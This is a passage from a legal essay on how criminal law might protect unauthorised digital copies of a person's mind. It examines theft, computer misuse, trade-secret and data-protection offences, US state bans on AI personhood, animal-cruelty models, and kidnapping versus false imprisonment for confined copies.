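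It would also have to say what happens if she changes her mind. While only a snapshot exists, Ana can require the company to delete it. Once someone has started an instance, deleting it would end the life of a person who may want to go on living, so Ana's right to withdraw consent can't include a right to demand deletion.

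## What the law protects today and how it could protect a copy

Under current law, a prosecutor could bring several charges against the employee for copying the file, but none for what he did to the workers or to the instance he tortured. The available offences protect the owners of computers and information, and occasionally the people the information describes.

### Charges over the file

A charge of theft would fail against someone who only copies a digital mind. In England, a thief must dishonestly appropriate someone else's property and intend to deprive them of it permanently. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student at Liverpool University had obtained the proof of an examination paper, intending to read and return it. Prosecutors charged him with stealing the confidential information in it, but the court held that such information is not property that can be stolen. The US Supreme Court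 reasoned similarly in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling had shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records between states, and the government prosecuted him under a statute on transporting stolen goods. The Court ruled for him on those counts because someone who infringes a copyright neither takes physical control of it nor wholly deprives the owner of its use. Ana and the hosting company likewise still have everything they had before the employee made his copy, unless he also took a disk, which would be theft of the disk.

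Courts have treated taking digital things as theft when the owner loses them. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a youth who, with a friend, had beaten and threatened a boy until he gave up a virtual amulet and mask in the online game RuneScape. If the employee had moved Ana to his own servers and deleted her from the company's, a Dutch prosecutor could likewise argue that he stole her, but that argument would treat Ana as property, like the amulet.

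The offence of unauthorised access to a computer fits better. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it carries up to two years in prison. The House of Lords held in 1999 that an employee who may open some customers' records can commit the offence by opening others, so the employee in Ana's case is probably guilty unless his job included working with her file. American federal law is narrower for insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate it when he looked up a licence plate in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An engineer whose duties include backing up Ana might therefore copy her for any purpose without committing the federal offence.

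In both countries, only the company's permission counts. If Ana's host orders the copying, nobody has gained unauthorised access, even if Ana objects. The American maximum sentence rises if the offender acted for profit or if the information was worth more than $5,000, but not because the file contains someone who can suffer. The British Act also has an aggravated offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, for gaining unauthorised access in order to commit another serious crime. Torturing a copy is not yet a crime, so it does not count as that other crime. If Parliament made it a crime with a long enough sentence, the aggravated offence would cover the employee's break-in without amendment.

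An American trade-secrets charge could bring up to ten years in prison. The prosecutor would have to show that the file was valuable because it was secret and that its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, which a company that hosts minds could probably do. The employee must also have meant to use the file for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner. Running a thousand copies as workers would meet that requirement, but torturing a copy would meet it only if someone stood to benefit economically, for example by charging viewers. The law would treat the secret's owner as the victim and the harm as commercial.

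Copyright offers even weaker protection, because a brain has no author and a scan that faithfully records one involves little creativity. Programmers may hold copyright in the software that runs Ana, and the employee may have infringed that. In the US, the five-year maximum sentence applies only to commercial infringers who make at least ten copies with a total retail value above $2,500 within 180 days. The thousand workers easily meet the first threshold, but the court would need evidence of Ana's retail price to decide whether they meet the second.

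Data protection law comes closer to Ana's own complaint, which was about control over her mind. But in the European Union and the UK it protects only living human beings, so it covers her only in the variant where she is one. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to process the data. Here too, the law requires the company's consent rather than Ana's, and the maximum penalty is a fine. European law also lets people require an organisation to erase data about them, subject to exceptions. If a copy is merely data about its source, the living Ana could demand the erasure of all thousand workers, and erasing them would count as respecting her privacy.

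Likeness laws protect people from imitation. According to the law firm Orrick, people in Tennessee can sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without permission, or who distributes a tool whose primary function is to produce such a likeness. The employee kept his copies to himself, and their main function was work. If he had hired them out to the public under Ana's name, she might have a claim, but only for the use of her voice and face.

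The UK has a better model for the secret scan. Under section 45 of the Human Tissue Act 2004, it is an offence to have someone's bodily material, such as a hair or a trace of saliva, with the intention of having its DNA analysed without consent and using the results for a purpose outside the Act's list of exceptions, which includes medical treatment and the detection of crime. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence applies even if the hair is worthless or the person threw it away, and it is complete before anyone analyses the DNA. If the person has died, consent can come from a decision they made while alive or from a close relative.

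Section 45 does not cover a harmless scan of the living Ana's brain, because the scanner takes no bodily material. Parliament could use the same structure to make it a crime to hold a brain scan with intent to build a working model of the mind without the consent of the person scanned. That would address Ana's complaint before a second mind exists. Once the copy was running, it would need a separate law to protect it.

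### Treating a mind as property

If ownership gives a person too little control over her mind, one response is to strengthen ownership rights. In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (JURIST, 2021), law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the television comedy *Upload* to examine where property and contract could lead. In the series, a company called Horizen scans dying customers and runs them in a virtual resort, where it can edit them, slow them down or delete them, depending on the payment plan. Marinotti and Lubin compare the story with real law at each step.

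Marinotti and Lubin begin with copyright. In the series, Horizen owns whatever its uploads create. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human authors, and in 2020 a court in Shenzhen gave Tencent the rights in articles written by its AI. An upload that counts as software would be in the same position as that AI. They then turn to contract law. Nathan, the main character, accepts Horizen's terms of service while lying on a hospital trolley. A California court will refuse to enforce a standard-form contract only if its terms are harsh or one-sided, however much pressure the customer was under. Marinotti and Lubin expect the courts in the series to disregard what happens to an upload, because an upload is not a legal person.

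That last step seems too quick. Nathan was a legal person when he accepted the terms, so a court could ask how harsh they were for him. But after his death somebody else would have to bring the case, and the obvious candidate is his girlfriend, who pays for the account and controls what he wears and eats. In this business, the survivor buys the upload. In the series, human rights activists campaign for poor people to have access to uploading too, which Marinotti and Lubin describe as a right to enter "a labor camp and retail shop for consciousnesses".

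A real proposal in Colorado, the *AMPLIFY Act* (initiative #374 of the state's 2025–2026 cycle), would give control to the individual instead of the company. It would recognise a resident's legal interest in her "digital soul", defined as the identity-linked "biometric, behavioral, derived, and identifying information" attributable to her. It would impose duties on any "covered operator", meaning anyone who collects, infers, stores, transfers, licenses or commercialises such material. A resident could not sign the interest away by accepting terms of service, as Nathan did. Only a specific, revocable and verifiable authorisation would count, and an operator's duties would still apply if it converted the material into another format. Data would count as anonymous only if nobody could reasonably use them to identify, profile or "reconstitute" a resident. The word "reconstitute" is the draft's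 closest reference to copying a mind.

The draft creates no crime and leaves remedies to other laws and to companion bills in a planned set of thirty-three. Colorado's legislative staff received it, the first step in the state's initiative process. A proposal then needs an official title and enough signatures to reach the ballot, and it is unclear whether this one got that far. If it became law, a living Ana in Denver could object when an operator exploited a model of her commercially. But a copy of her would apparently be part of her digital soul, so she could license it.

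### Why crimes against persons do not reach a copy

A charge of detaining or torturing the copies would describe what the employee did much better, but it would fail because those offences need a human victim. New York's penal code, for instance, defines the victim of homicide as "a human being who has been born and is alive". Civil law often requires birth too. *Analysis of Arnim Zola's Mind Upload into a Computer* (Kanpai, Prabhananda and colleagues, 2025), a paper by seven law students in Bangkok, notes that legal capacity begins at birth in both the German and Thai civil codes. It concludes that under present law an uploaded mind would not have the rights of the original. This point is hard to fault, since the thousand workers were never born.

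Some offences refer only to a "person", and many codes define that word to include corporations. Legislatures include corporations so that they can be defendants, own property and bring claims. Courts read the word according to its context, and in an offence against someone's body or liberty it means a human being. A prosecutor who argued that a copy can be a person if a company can, since a copy has feelings, would therefore probably fail.

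Under a long-standing rule of criminal law, courts may not extend an offence by analogy to conduct that the legislature did not cover, however similar or wicked the conduct is. This makes it hard for even a bold judge to stretch existing law to cover Ana's case. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, states the rule outright, and national courts have followed it in much easier cases than hers. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a "motor vehicle" under a statute on stolen vehicles. In 1899 Germany's highest court refused to treat electricity as a "thing" that could be stolen, and the parliament had to create a separate offence the following year.

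*Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970) is the closest parallel. A California man attacked his pregnant former wife to kill the fetus, which was stillborn. The state's supreme court held that a fetus was not a "human being" under the murder statute and that only the legislature could make it one. Within months the legislature amended the statute to cover the killing of "a human being, or a fetus", without having to decide whether a fetus was a person for any other purpose.

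The rule exists so that people know in advance what is criminal, and so that elected legislators, not judges, decide it. The employee can't plausibly claim he needed a warning against torture. But a judge who convicted him by analogy would also put a researcher at risk of prosecution for running a language model that someone later claims was in pain.

American courts have been reluctant to widen the meaning of "person" even outside criminal law, where the rule does not bind them. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously refused to free five elephants from a zoo by habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The court wrote that the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Animal Law*. It said the answer did not depend on its regard for the animals.

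### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have addressed the question through legislation instead of leaving it to their courts. Alexander and Caviola (2026) count bills denying AI personhood or consciousness in twelve states since 2022. Four of the bills had become law by September 2026.

Idaho was the first state to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but does not affect existing corporations. It took effect in July 2022, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reports. Utah followed in 2024 with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted*, which bars governmental entities from granting or recognising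 legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, changes the definition of "person" used throughout the state's code to exclude AI, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

Tennessee's exclusion covers the emulated Ana because she runs as a software program. In Idaho and Utah, she could argue that she is not artificial intelligence because her mind came from a human brain and nobody designed it. She is also hardly an inanimate object. Utah's list ends with a broad category, "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", but biologists do not assign computer programs to taxonomic domains.

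Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would leave her fewer options. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computational methods, which describes an emulation almost exactly. The bill would declare such systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. It also counts anyone who controls, deploys or operates a system as its "owner". Read literally, the bill would make the employee the owner of the workers he stole. It would also give him their earnings, because they go to the person responsible for deploying or operating the system.

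Declaring AI nonsentient is worse for a copy than denying it personhood. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals in the same provisions as AI, yet both states punish cruelty to animals. So a state can deny a copy personhood and still make torturing it a crime. But a prosecutor can hardly prove that a victim suffered if the court must treat it as nonsentient for all purposes. Ohio would have to repeal or override its declaration before it could protect copies.

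The Ohio bill has not passed and was still in committee in 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and none afterwards. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. That same month, a Missouri Senate committee heard a bill much like Ohio's. A representative of Missouri's chamber of commerce told senators that the bill's unclear definitions would lead to lawsuits and deter investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Neither the Oklahoma bill nor the Missouri bill was among the four enacted by September.

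The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which also brought the elephants' case, is challenging Utah's law in court. It argues that the legislature breached the separation of powers in the state constitution by taking away the courts' power to develop the common law. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the plaintiffs lack standing and that the dispute is a political question. The case was still pending in June 2026.

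### Arguments for and against the bans

Sponsors mostly worry about liability. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, says in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He fears that the company behind a self-driving car will blame the software for a crash. Buczek (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator has a similar aim in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. The Tennessee sponsors had other concerns too. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions machines that companies have appointed as chief executives and chatbots that have run for office.

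Some sponsors have other reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor in Ohio, has appealed to the religious doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and expects AI to be "forever and always" non-sentient. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, interviewed or wrote to sponsors in Idaho and Utah and concluded that they use genetics as the test of personhood. That test fits both states' homicide statutes, which protect embryos, but it doesn't explain why both states treat corporations, which have no genome, as legal persons. It would also, oddly, exclude the emulated Ana, who has a human being's memories and attachments but no DNA.

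Kalantry nevertheless agrees that today's AI should not be a legal person, and she gives better reasons. An AI has no assets, so if the law made it answerable for its own conduct, the people it injured might have to sue an entity that couldn't pay while the developer kept the profits. Courts seldom look past a corporate structure to hold whoever set it up liable. But she also describes a Californian law that forbids defendants to argue that the AI acted autonomously. That law keeps companies from blaming their software, and it leaves open whether an AI could ever be a legal person.

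Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make a broader case against AI personhood. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack what personhood requires, a unified subject whose strongly good or bad experiences endure over time. They also fear that granting AI almost any right would lead to more rights until humans lost control. Copying increases that risk, and even Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, concede that a single company could create enormous numbers of digital "persons" and, if these could vote, overwhelm an electorate.

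Hoel and Aguirre distinguish powers, such as voting and holding property, from protections, such as the right not to be tortured. This distinction is useful for Ana's copies, perhaps more than they intended, because a mind that lasts one day should not vote but can still be tortured. A law against torturing a copy would not give it any wealth or influence. Some protections do limit human control, though. If the law banned pausing or deleting digital minds, nobody could lawfully stop a dangerous one, so lawmakers should be more cautious about a right to keep running than about a right not to suffer.

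The main objection to the bans is that they permanently settle an open question. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by the campaigner Tony Rost, points out that none of them expires or provides for scientific review. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests that the bans should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a body such as the National Academies should be able to trigger a review. Either change would address the sponsors' worries about liability as well as a permanent ban would.

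Most of this argument concerns AI as a wrongdoer, a property owner or a voter. A copy that someone has locked up needs the law to recognise it as a victim, and a state could do that without giving it the right to own property or vote.

### Three ways to protect a copy

The most complete protection would be full personhood, under which the law would treat a digital mind as a human being for all purposes. Every offence against the person, from assault to murder, would then apply to it without a separate amendment for each. Corporate-style personhood would not do this, because the right to sign contracts does not give a digital mind a body that can be assaulted or a liberty that can be taken away. But few legislatures would accept full personhood just to convict one employee, because it would also give copies every other right that human beings have. Each of the thousand workers could vote,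 and each could claim Ana's house because it remembered buying it. Courts would also have to settle a thousand claims to the same bank account without established rules for doing so.

A second approach would give digital minds a limited bundle of rights. Kamil Muzyka's *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2014) raised the question of personhood rights for both kinds of digital mind, and the two kinds need not receive the same bundle. A writer named Martin proposes the most detailed test in the online series *Legal Personhood* (2025). A digital mind that claims a right must first show that it can understand and exercise the right, and then that it can understand and keep the duties that come with it. Finally, the court asks whether the authorities could impose the proper consequences if the mind broke those duties. In Martin's example,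 a mind that claims freedom of speech must be able to avoid libel, and someone must be able to punish it if it doesn't.

This is sensible for powers such as making contracts, since nobody should sign one with a system that can move to another network to avoid paying. Martin accepts that a mind able to copy itself freely might have fewer rights than one that stays on a single server. But the approach works badly for victims. The right not to be tortured comes with no obvious duty, so an instance might pass the second and third steps by default. However, Martin also thinks that courts must be able to identify each mind as a discrete entity, probably by an identifier it receives when someone creates it, and that minds without an identifier will have little or no legal standing. The employee would not have registered the workers, so under such a rule, keeping them secret would deprive them of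 the rights he was violating.

The legal scholar Jessica Berg has a theory that suits digital copies better. As Kalantry describes it, something that is not biologically human can qualify for limited personhood because it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, and it then receives only the rights that serve those interests. A sentient animal might have a right to freedom from torture but no right to property. A copy would not have to show that it could behave responsibly. But a right of this kind does not create a crime, so the legislature would have to attach an offence and a penalty to each right it wanted prosecutors to enforce.

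The third approach does not require personhood. The UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering, and the maximum sentence in England and Wales is five years in prison. The animal has no rights or duties and usually has an owner, but the owner can go to prison for making it suffer. An animal can also count as a victim in the technical sense. In *State v. Nix* (2014), the Oregon Supreme Court held that each neglected animal on a man's farm was a separate victim for the purpose of counting his convictions, though it later vacated the ruling because it lacked jurisdiction.

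Such a law would cover the instance that the employee tortured, and legislators could pass it in Idaho or Utah without changing the personhood bans. But people may lawfully own, confine and work animals, and kill them humanely. If the thousand workers are merely bored and homesick, a cruelty statute would probably not free them, and it would let the employee delete them painlessly when the job was done.

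| What the employee does | Full personhood | Limited bundle of rights | Cruelty-style offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortures an instance | Crime | Crime only if the bundle includes this right and a penalty | Crime |
| Confines workers and makes them work | Crime | Crime only if the bundle includes this right and a penalty | Crime only if they suffer unnecessarily |
| Deletes a worker painlessly | Crime | Crime only if the bundle includes this right and a penalty | Usually lawful |

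A legislature could combine the second and third approaches by naming digital minds as victims in particular offences, as California did with the fetus. It could start with torture, where the case is clearest, and then add detention and forced labour, defined to fit a copy. This would take more drafting than declaring digital minds to be persons, but legislators could agree on each offence without agreeing on what a copy is.

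### Defining a protected mind

Every approach must define the minds it covers. A statute that protected "any conscious computer system" would be nearly useless, because experts would contradict one another at trial and programmers could not tell in advance whether they were breaking the law. Behaviour alone is no better a test, since a language model trained on human writing can describe agony fluently whether or not it feels anything.

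When a fact is hard to prove case by case, criminal law can replace it with something measurable. Driving over the legal blood-alcohol limit, for example, is an offence, and the prosecutor need not prove that the driver was impaired. A statute on digital minds could likewise protect certain kinds of system. The prosecutor would have to prove that the victim belonged to a protected kind, but a charge of torture would still require proof of suffering.

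Emulations of human beings could be on the list from the start, since it is safer to assume, as Sandberg does, that they feel. The definition should depend on how the system was made and how much of the brain it includes, because investigators can check both. Researchers conventionally call a model "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons, but this would be a poor legal threshold because an exploiter could stop at 89%. A lower threshold would be harder to evade, and an exemption for models of isolated circuits, such as part of the hippocampus, would leave most research unaffected.

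AI systems need a different procedure, and animal welfare law has one. The 2006 Act covers vertebrates, and ministers may extend it to other animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that animals of that kind can experience pain or suffering. Similarly, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 names vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives, and lets ministers add other invertebrates. It also set up an expert committee to examine government policy. Rost presents the committee as an alternative to deciding by statute which species qualify, but the Act does both.

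For AI, the 2006 standard is probably too strict, because no one may ever be satisfied that a machine feels pain. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch proposes a lower standard, under which a system becomes a candidate for protection once the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient. A statute could let an independent committee apply that standard to types of system, publish its reasons and recommend additions to the list. The committee could reasonably use Shiller's five traits, which were too broad as a definition, to choose which systems to examine first. For each type of system it recommended, it would also have to specify what counts as a single mind.

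Companies would have a reason to build systems that stay off the list. Hoel and Aguirre would welcome that, as they recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, which are designed to have minimal capacity for consciousness. But a company might change only the feature the committee had named and leave the capacity to suffer intact, so the committee would need the power to inspect how a system works. The list would also need regular review, both to add systems and to remove them. If it included a machine that feels nothing, anyone who deleted or altered that machine in the ordinary course of research might be prosecuted without having harmed anybody.

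However the list is drafted, adding a new kind of system would protect it only from then on, because a legislature cannot fairly punish conduct that was lawful at the time. If the first AI system that can suffer comes as a surprise, whatever people did to it before it was listed will not have been a crime.

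## Copying as kidnapping or unlawful detention

Suppose a legislature has decided that Ana and her copies count as persons in its offences against liberty. Unlawful detention, which English and American lawyers call false imprisonment, would then fit what the employee did to the running copies much better than kidnapping would. Kidnapping is the more obvious charge, but it mostly fails because nobody took Ana anywhere or removed the copies from anywhere.

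### How far the proposal has got

No legislature, and apparently no scholar, has worked out a proposal to treat copying a mind without consent as kidnapping. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closest to a ban on the copying itself, suggesting that governments could prohibit attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. The suggestion takes up half a sentence and specifies no offence or penalty. The paper also remarks that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protection for digital people would look like. Read literally, the ban would cover a chatbot that imitates a politician, since that could count as an attempt to "simulate" them. It might not protect Ana, because she is an emulation and may not count as a "living person".

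*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) comes closest to the idea of unlawful detention. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and keeps in a secure laboratory while it shapes her goals to suit human values. Emma indicates when asked that she would prefer to leave, and security measures stop her every time she tries to escape. Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs her by confining her, as it would wrong an innocent human prisoner, even when she isn't trying to escape. This is one of ten moral arguments they make about Emma's treatment, and they do not propose a criminal offence based on it.

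Earlier writers mostly thought of a stolen mind as stolen property. Sudia (2004), in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, expected artificial minds to strongly support copyright and trade secrets, because anyone who copied them would flood the market with rivals and drive down their wages. He also warned that a dishonest hosting service could cut off a mind's power, forge its signature and empty its bank account. Such a host could also refuse to let the mind leave, but Sudia proposed no offence for that. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, treats the theft of minds mainly as a security problem.

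The best argument for calling it kidnapping is that the copies suffer much like a kidnapper's victim, who is held in his power and cut off from her home and anyone who might help. Each of the thousand workers remembers going about Ana's life and then suddenly being on the employee's machine, which from its perspective is much like being abducted. If criminal law is concerned with the harm and not the method, it shouldn't matter that the employee duplicated a file instead of forcing someone into a van.

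This argument is strong, but it supports punishing the employee only for holding the workers captive. It would not apply if he had freed each worker the moment it woke, so punishing the copying itself would require a different offence.

### The elements of the offences

The table sets out three versions of kidnapping and three of unlawful detention. The Model Penal Code is a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have adapted. *R v D* is a House of Lords decision about a father who took his five-year-old daughter from her mother.

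| Offence | What the accused must do | What else the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping, Model Penal Code § 212.1 | Remove someone from their home or workplace, or a substantial distance from where they are; or confine them for a substantial period in a place of isolation | Force, threat or deception, and one of several purposes: to hold for ransom or as a hostage, to help commit a felony, to injure or terrorise, or to interfere with government |
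| Kidnapping, 18 U.S.C. § 1201 | Seize, confine, lure, abduct or carry away a person, and hold them for ransom, reward "or otherwise" | A federal link, such as the use of an interstate communications network |
| Kidnapping, England (*R v D*, 1984) | Take or carry away a person by force or fraud | No consent and no lawful excuse |
| False imprisonment, Model Penal Code § 212.3 | Restrain someone so as to interfere substantially with their liberty | Knowledge, and that the restraint was unlawful |
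| False imprisonment, England | Restrain someone's freedom of movement from a particular place | Intention or recklessness, and no lawful justification |
| Unlawful detention, German Criminal Code § 239 | Lock someone up, or deprive them of liberty by other means | Intention, and no valid agreement by the victim |

Ana herself is not a victim of any of these offences. She stayed on the hosting company's servers throughout, and afterwards she could do everything she could do before. In the variant where she is a living human, the result changes only if the clinic tricks her into the scanner or holds her there. The clinic might then be guilty of false imprisonment for an hour or so, whether or not it scanned her.

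### Where kidnapping fails for the copies

The English offence of kidnapping does not cover this case because it requires the defendant to take the victim. The copied worker began life as a separate person on the employee's machine, and the employee has kept it there ever since. The courts have not extended "taking" to other kinds of control. In 2007 the Court of Appeal quashed the kidnapping convictions of Robert Hendy-Freegard, who had posed as an MI5 agent and controlled his victims' lives for years with stories of assassins. They had travelled around the country on his orders but without him, and the court held that he had neither taken them nor deprived them of their liberty.

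A prosecutor could reply with David Lewis's theory of division, which holds that all the people who exist after a division already existed before it. If the worker shared Ana's early life, then it lived on the company's servers, and the employee moved it to his own without its consent. This is probably the only way to establish a taking. But the jury would have to be sure of a disputed theory of personal identity before it could convict, and the defence could raise doubt with a single philosopher's testimony that the worker is a new person. It would also be odd for the employee's guilt to depend on this theory, since the worker is just as much a captive if the theory is false.

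The Model Penal Code has the same difficulty with removal, but it also covers confinement in a place of isolation, which does not require that the victim was moved from anywhere. Thirty days on a secret server is surely a substantial period in a place of isolation. The Code also requires that the confinement serve one of certain purposes. The employee had such a purpose in holding the tortured instance, because he meant to terrorise it, and the Code's definition of bodily injury includes physical pain. His purpose in holding the workers would count only if what he made them do was itself a felony.

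However, the confinement must be achieved by force, threat or deception, and a copy that wakes up already sealed in has experienced none of these. The prosecutor would have to argue that a barrier the copy can't pass is a kind of continuing force. The Code has a separate rule for victims under fourteen, whose confinement is unlawful if a parent or guardian has not agreed to it. Every worker is under fourteen if its age is counted from the day the employee started it. Judges would probably be reluctant to accept that argument, but it shows how badly the Code's categories suit someone who is a month old but has forty years of memories.

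The federal kidnapping statute comes closest to covering this conduct. Its list of verbs includes "confines", "or otherwise" covers almost any motive, and the employee's use of the internet supplies the link to interstate commerce. In *Chatwin v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court said that the essence of the crime is that the victim is seized and held against their will. The defence could argue from this that the listed verbs describe ways of taking someone who was previously free. The statute contains no such limit, and a court might well convict. But the conviction would be for confining and holding the copy, which false imprisonment already punishes, so charging it as kidnapping would add only a heavier sentence, up to life imprisonment.

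### Why unlawful detention fits better

False imprisonment does not depend on how the confinement began. An Austrian court sentenced Josef Fritzl in 2009 for crimes that included unlawful detention. Three of the people he had kept in his cellar were born there. He was detaining them even though he had not taken them from anywhere and they had never been free.

The same reasoning applies to the thousand workers and to the tortured instance. The employee knows they are there, intends to keep them there and has no lawful reason to. If they count as persons, his conduct meets the elements of the offence in English, American and German law from the moment each instance starts, and the crime continues until he releases that instance. The offence also rightly excludes anyone who copies Ana without permission but frees the copy at once.

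The victim has to be the individual instance. Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction setting, describes jurisdictions where rights belong to the whole group of copies, and erasing one of them is mere vandalism. Under such a rule, the employee could argue that Ana is still free, so the person has lost only part of her freedom. English law has long held that a partial obstruction is not imprisonment. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), men who had fenced off part of a bridge for spectators of a boat race stopped someone from going forward through the enclosure. They had not imprisoned him, because he could go back. But Ana's freedom to go where she likes does not help the worker.

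Penalties for detention can depend on how the victim was treated and how long they were held. Under the Model Penal Code, false imprisonment is only a misdemeanour, but a captor who exposes the victim to serious injury or holds them in servitude commits a more serious offence. In Germany the maximum sentence is normally five years, but it rises to ten if the victim loses their liberty for more than a week. A copy running at a thousand times human speed experiences a week in about ten minutes. The law should count the time the victim experiences, because otherwise a captor could keep someone in solitary confinement for what felt like a year and be guilty of detaining them for less than nine hours. It should also count outside time, because a copy that runs for a month at a hundredth of human speed experiences only about seven hours but misses a month of its friends' lives. A legislature could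 use whichever period is longer.

### What it means for software to leave

A human prisoner leaves by walking out, but for a digital mind, leaving could mean moving to other hardware, communicating over a network, or being able to stop.

**Transfer** is the form of release closest to walking out. To move a program, one computer sends a copy of its state and another starts it, so the old process must end or there will be two. If the employee sends a worker's current state to a computer the worker owns but leaves the original running, he has freed one person and still holds another, and both remember asking to leave. A court that orders a release should therefore require him to pause the instance, send its complete state and start it only on the new computer. Data centres already move running programs this way with very short interruptions. Some philosophers think that even this ends one life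 and begins another. A copy who agrees with them may prefer to stay where it is and have the computer handed over instead, and the law could let it choose.

**Network access** is more like having a telephone and visitors, which a prisoner may have and a free person may lack. Still, a mind without a body does most things over a network, so isolation makes the confinement worse and is good evidence that it is intentional. Speed matters too. The Gizmodo article on Sandberg's talk raised the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal with people outside. An operator who slows a copy to a thousandth of human speed could truthfully say that it is free to send messages, but the copy would be too slow to hold a conversation with them.

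**The power to stop** is the easiest exit to require because it needs nobody else's hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes something slightly weaker, that sentient digital minds must have some capacity to express a desire to exit their circumstances. Every copy should have at least that. But a stop button alone does not make a copy free, just as a cyanide capsule does not free a prisoner. The operator could even tell a court that the copy must have been content because it never pressed the button. A pause with a guaranteed restart somewhere else would be a real exit, but that is effectively a transfer.

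So freedom to leave should mean freedom to transfer. An operator confines a copy if he prevents it from finding a host that would accept it, or from moving to one. This would also apply to Ana's own hosting company if she fell behind on her bills and wanted to move to a cheaper host. An English innkeeper may hold a guest's luggage until the guest pays, but a court ruled in 1838 that he may not detain the guest. Similarly, Ana's host could keep her virtual belongings until she paid, but it would have to let her transfer.

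### Copies with nowhere else to run

The case is harder if the employee unlocks everything and says the copy may go, but it has no money and no other host will take it. The employee could rely on *Herd v Weardale Steel* (1915), in which a miner refused work he thought dangerous and asked to be brought up before his shift ended. The company made him wait. The House of Lords held that the company had not imprisoned him, because he had gone down on agreed terms and it had no duty to bring him up early.

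The human rights cases also distinguish between stopping someone and failing to help them. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights restricts deprivations of liberty, and in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) the UK Supreme Court considered when people in care have been deprived of theirs. The judgment quotes a writer on mental health law, who said, "Mere inability is not lack of freedom." The court agreed with a lower court that a twelve-year-old girl with profound disabilities, who could neither walk out nor form the wish to, had not been deprived of her liberty. Her carers supervised her constantly, but they were not preventing her from doing anything she could otherwise have done.

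Neither case gives the employee a defence, because the miner had agreed to go down and the girl's carers had not made her disabled. The employee put the copy where it is, unable to survive without him, and criminal law often requires people to deal with dangers they have created. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, having started the fire, he had to do something about it. Similarly, whoever starts a copy should have to keep it running until it can go elsewhere, and help it look for somewhere to go.

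By contrast, a host that takes in a stranded copy out of kindness is not detaining it if the host would let it leave once it could. This applies a test from the revised code of practice that the UK Supreme Court approved. When a patient is too ill to leave a hospital, staff should ask whether they would let the patient go if the patient were able to.

The possibility of leaving must also be more than theoretical. In *Amuur v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that France had deprived four Somali asylum seekers of their liberty in an airport transit zone. They were free to fly out, but no other country was ready to give them comparable protection. In a later case about a Hungarian border zone, which the UK court discusses, the judges gave weight to the applicants' choice to enter, whereas a copy has not chosen to enter the place where it wakes.

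### Snapshots and paused instances

A snapshot of a mind cannot be imprisoned before it is run. The UK Supreme Court considered people in a catatonic state, who cannot control their bodies or express any view. It concluded that it makes no sense to speak of depriving them of physical liberty, because they have none to exercise and nobody is overriding their will. A snapshot has even less liberty to exercise, since it has not yet lived as a separate person.

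A stored copy may still deserve some respect. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* suggests that the law might treat a stored upload like human remains and protect it from desecration. That would suit a snapshot of someone who has died, and would give families a way to object to what a company does with it. It suits Ana's case less well, because she is alive and would probably want the copy deleted.

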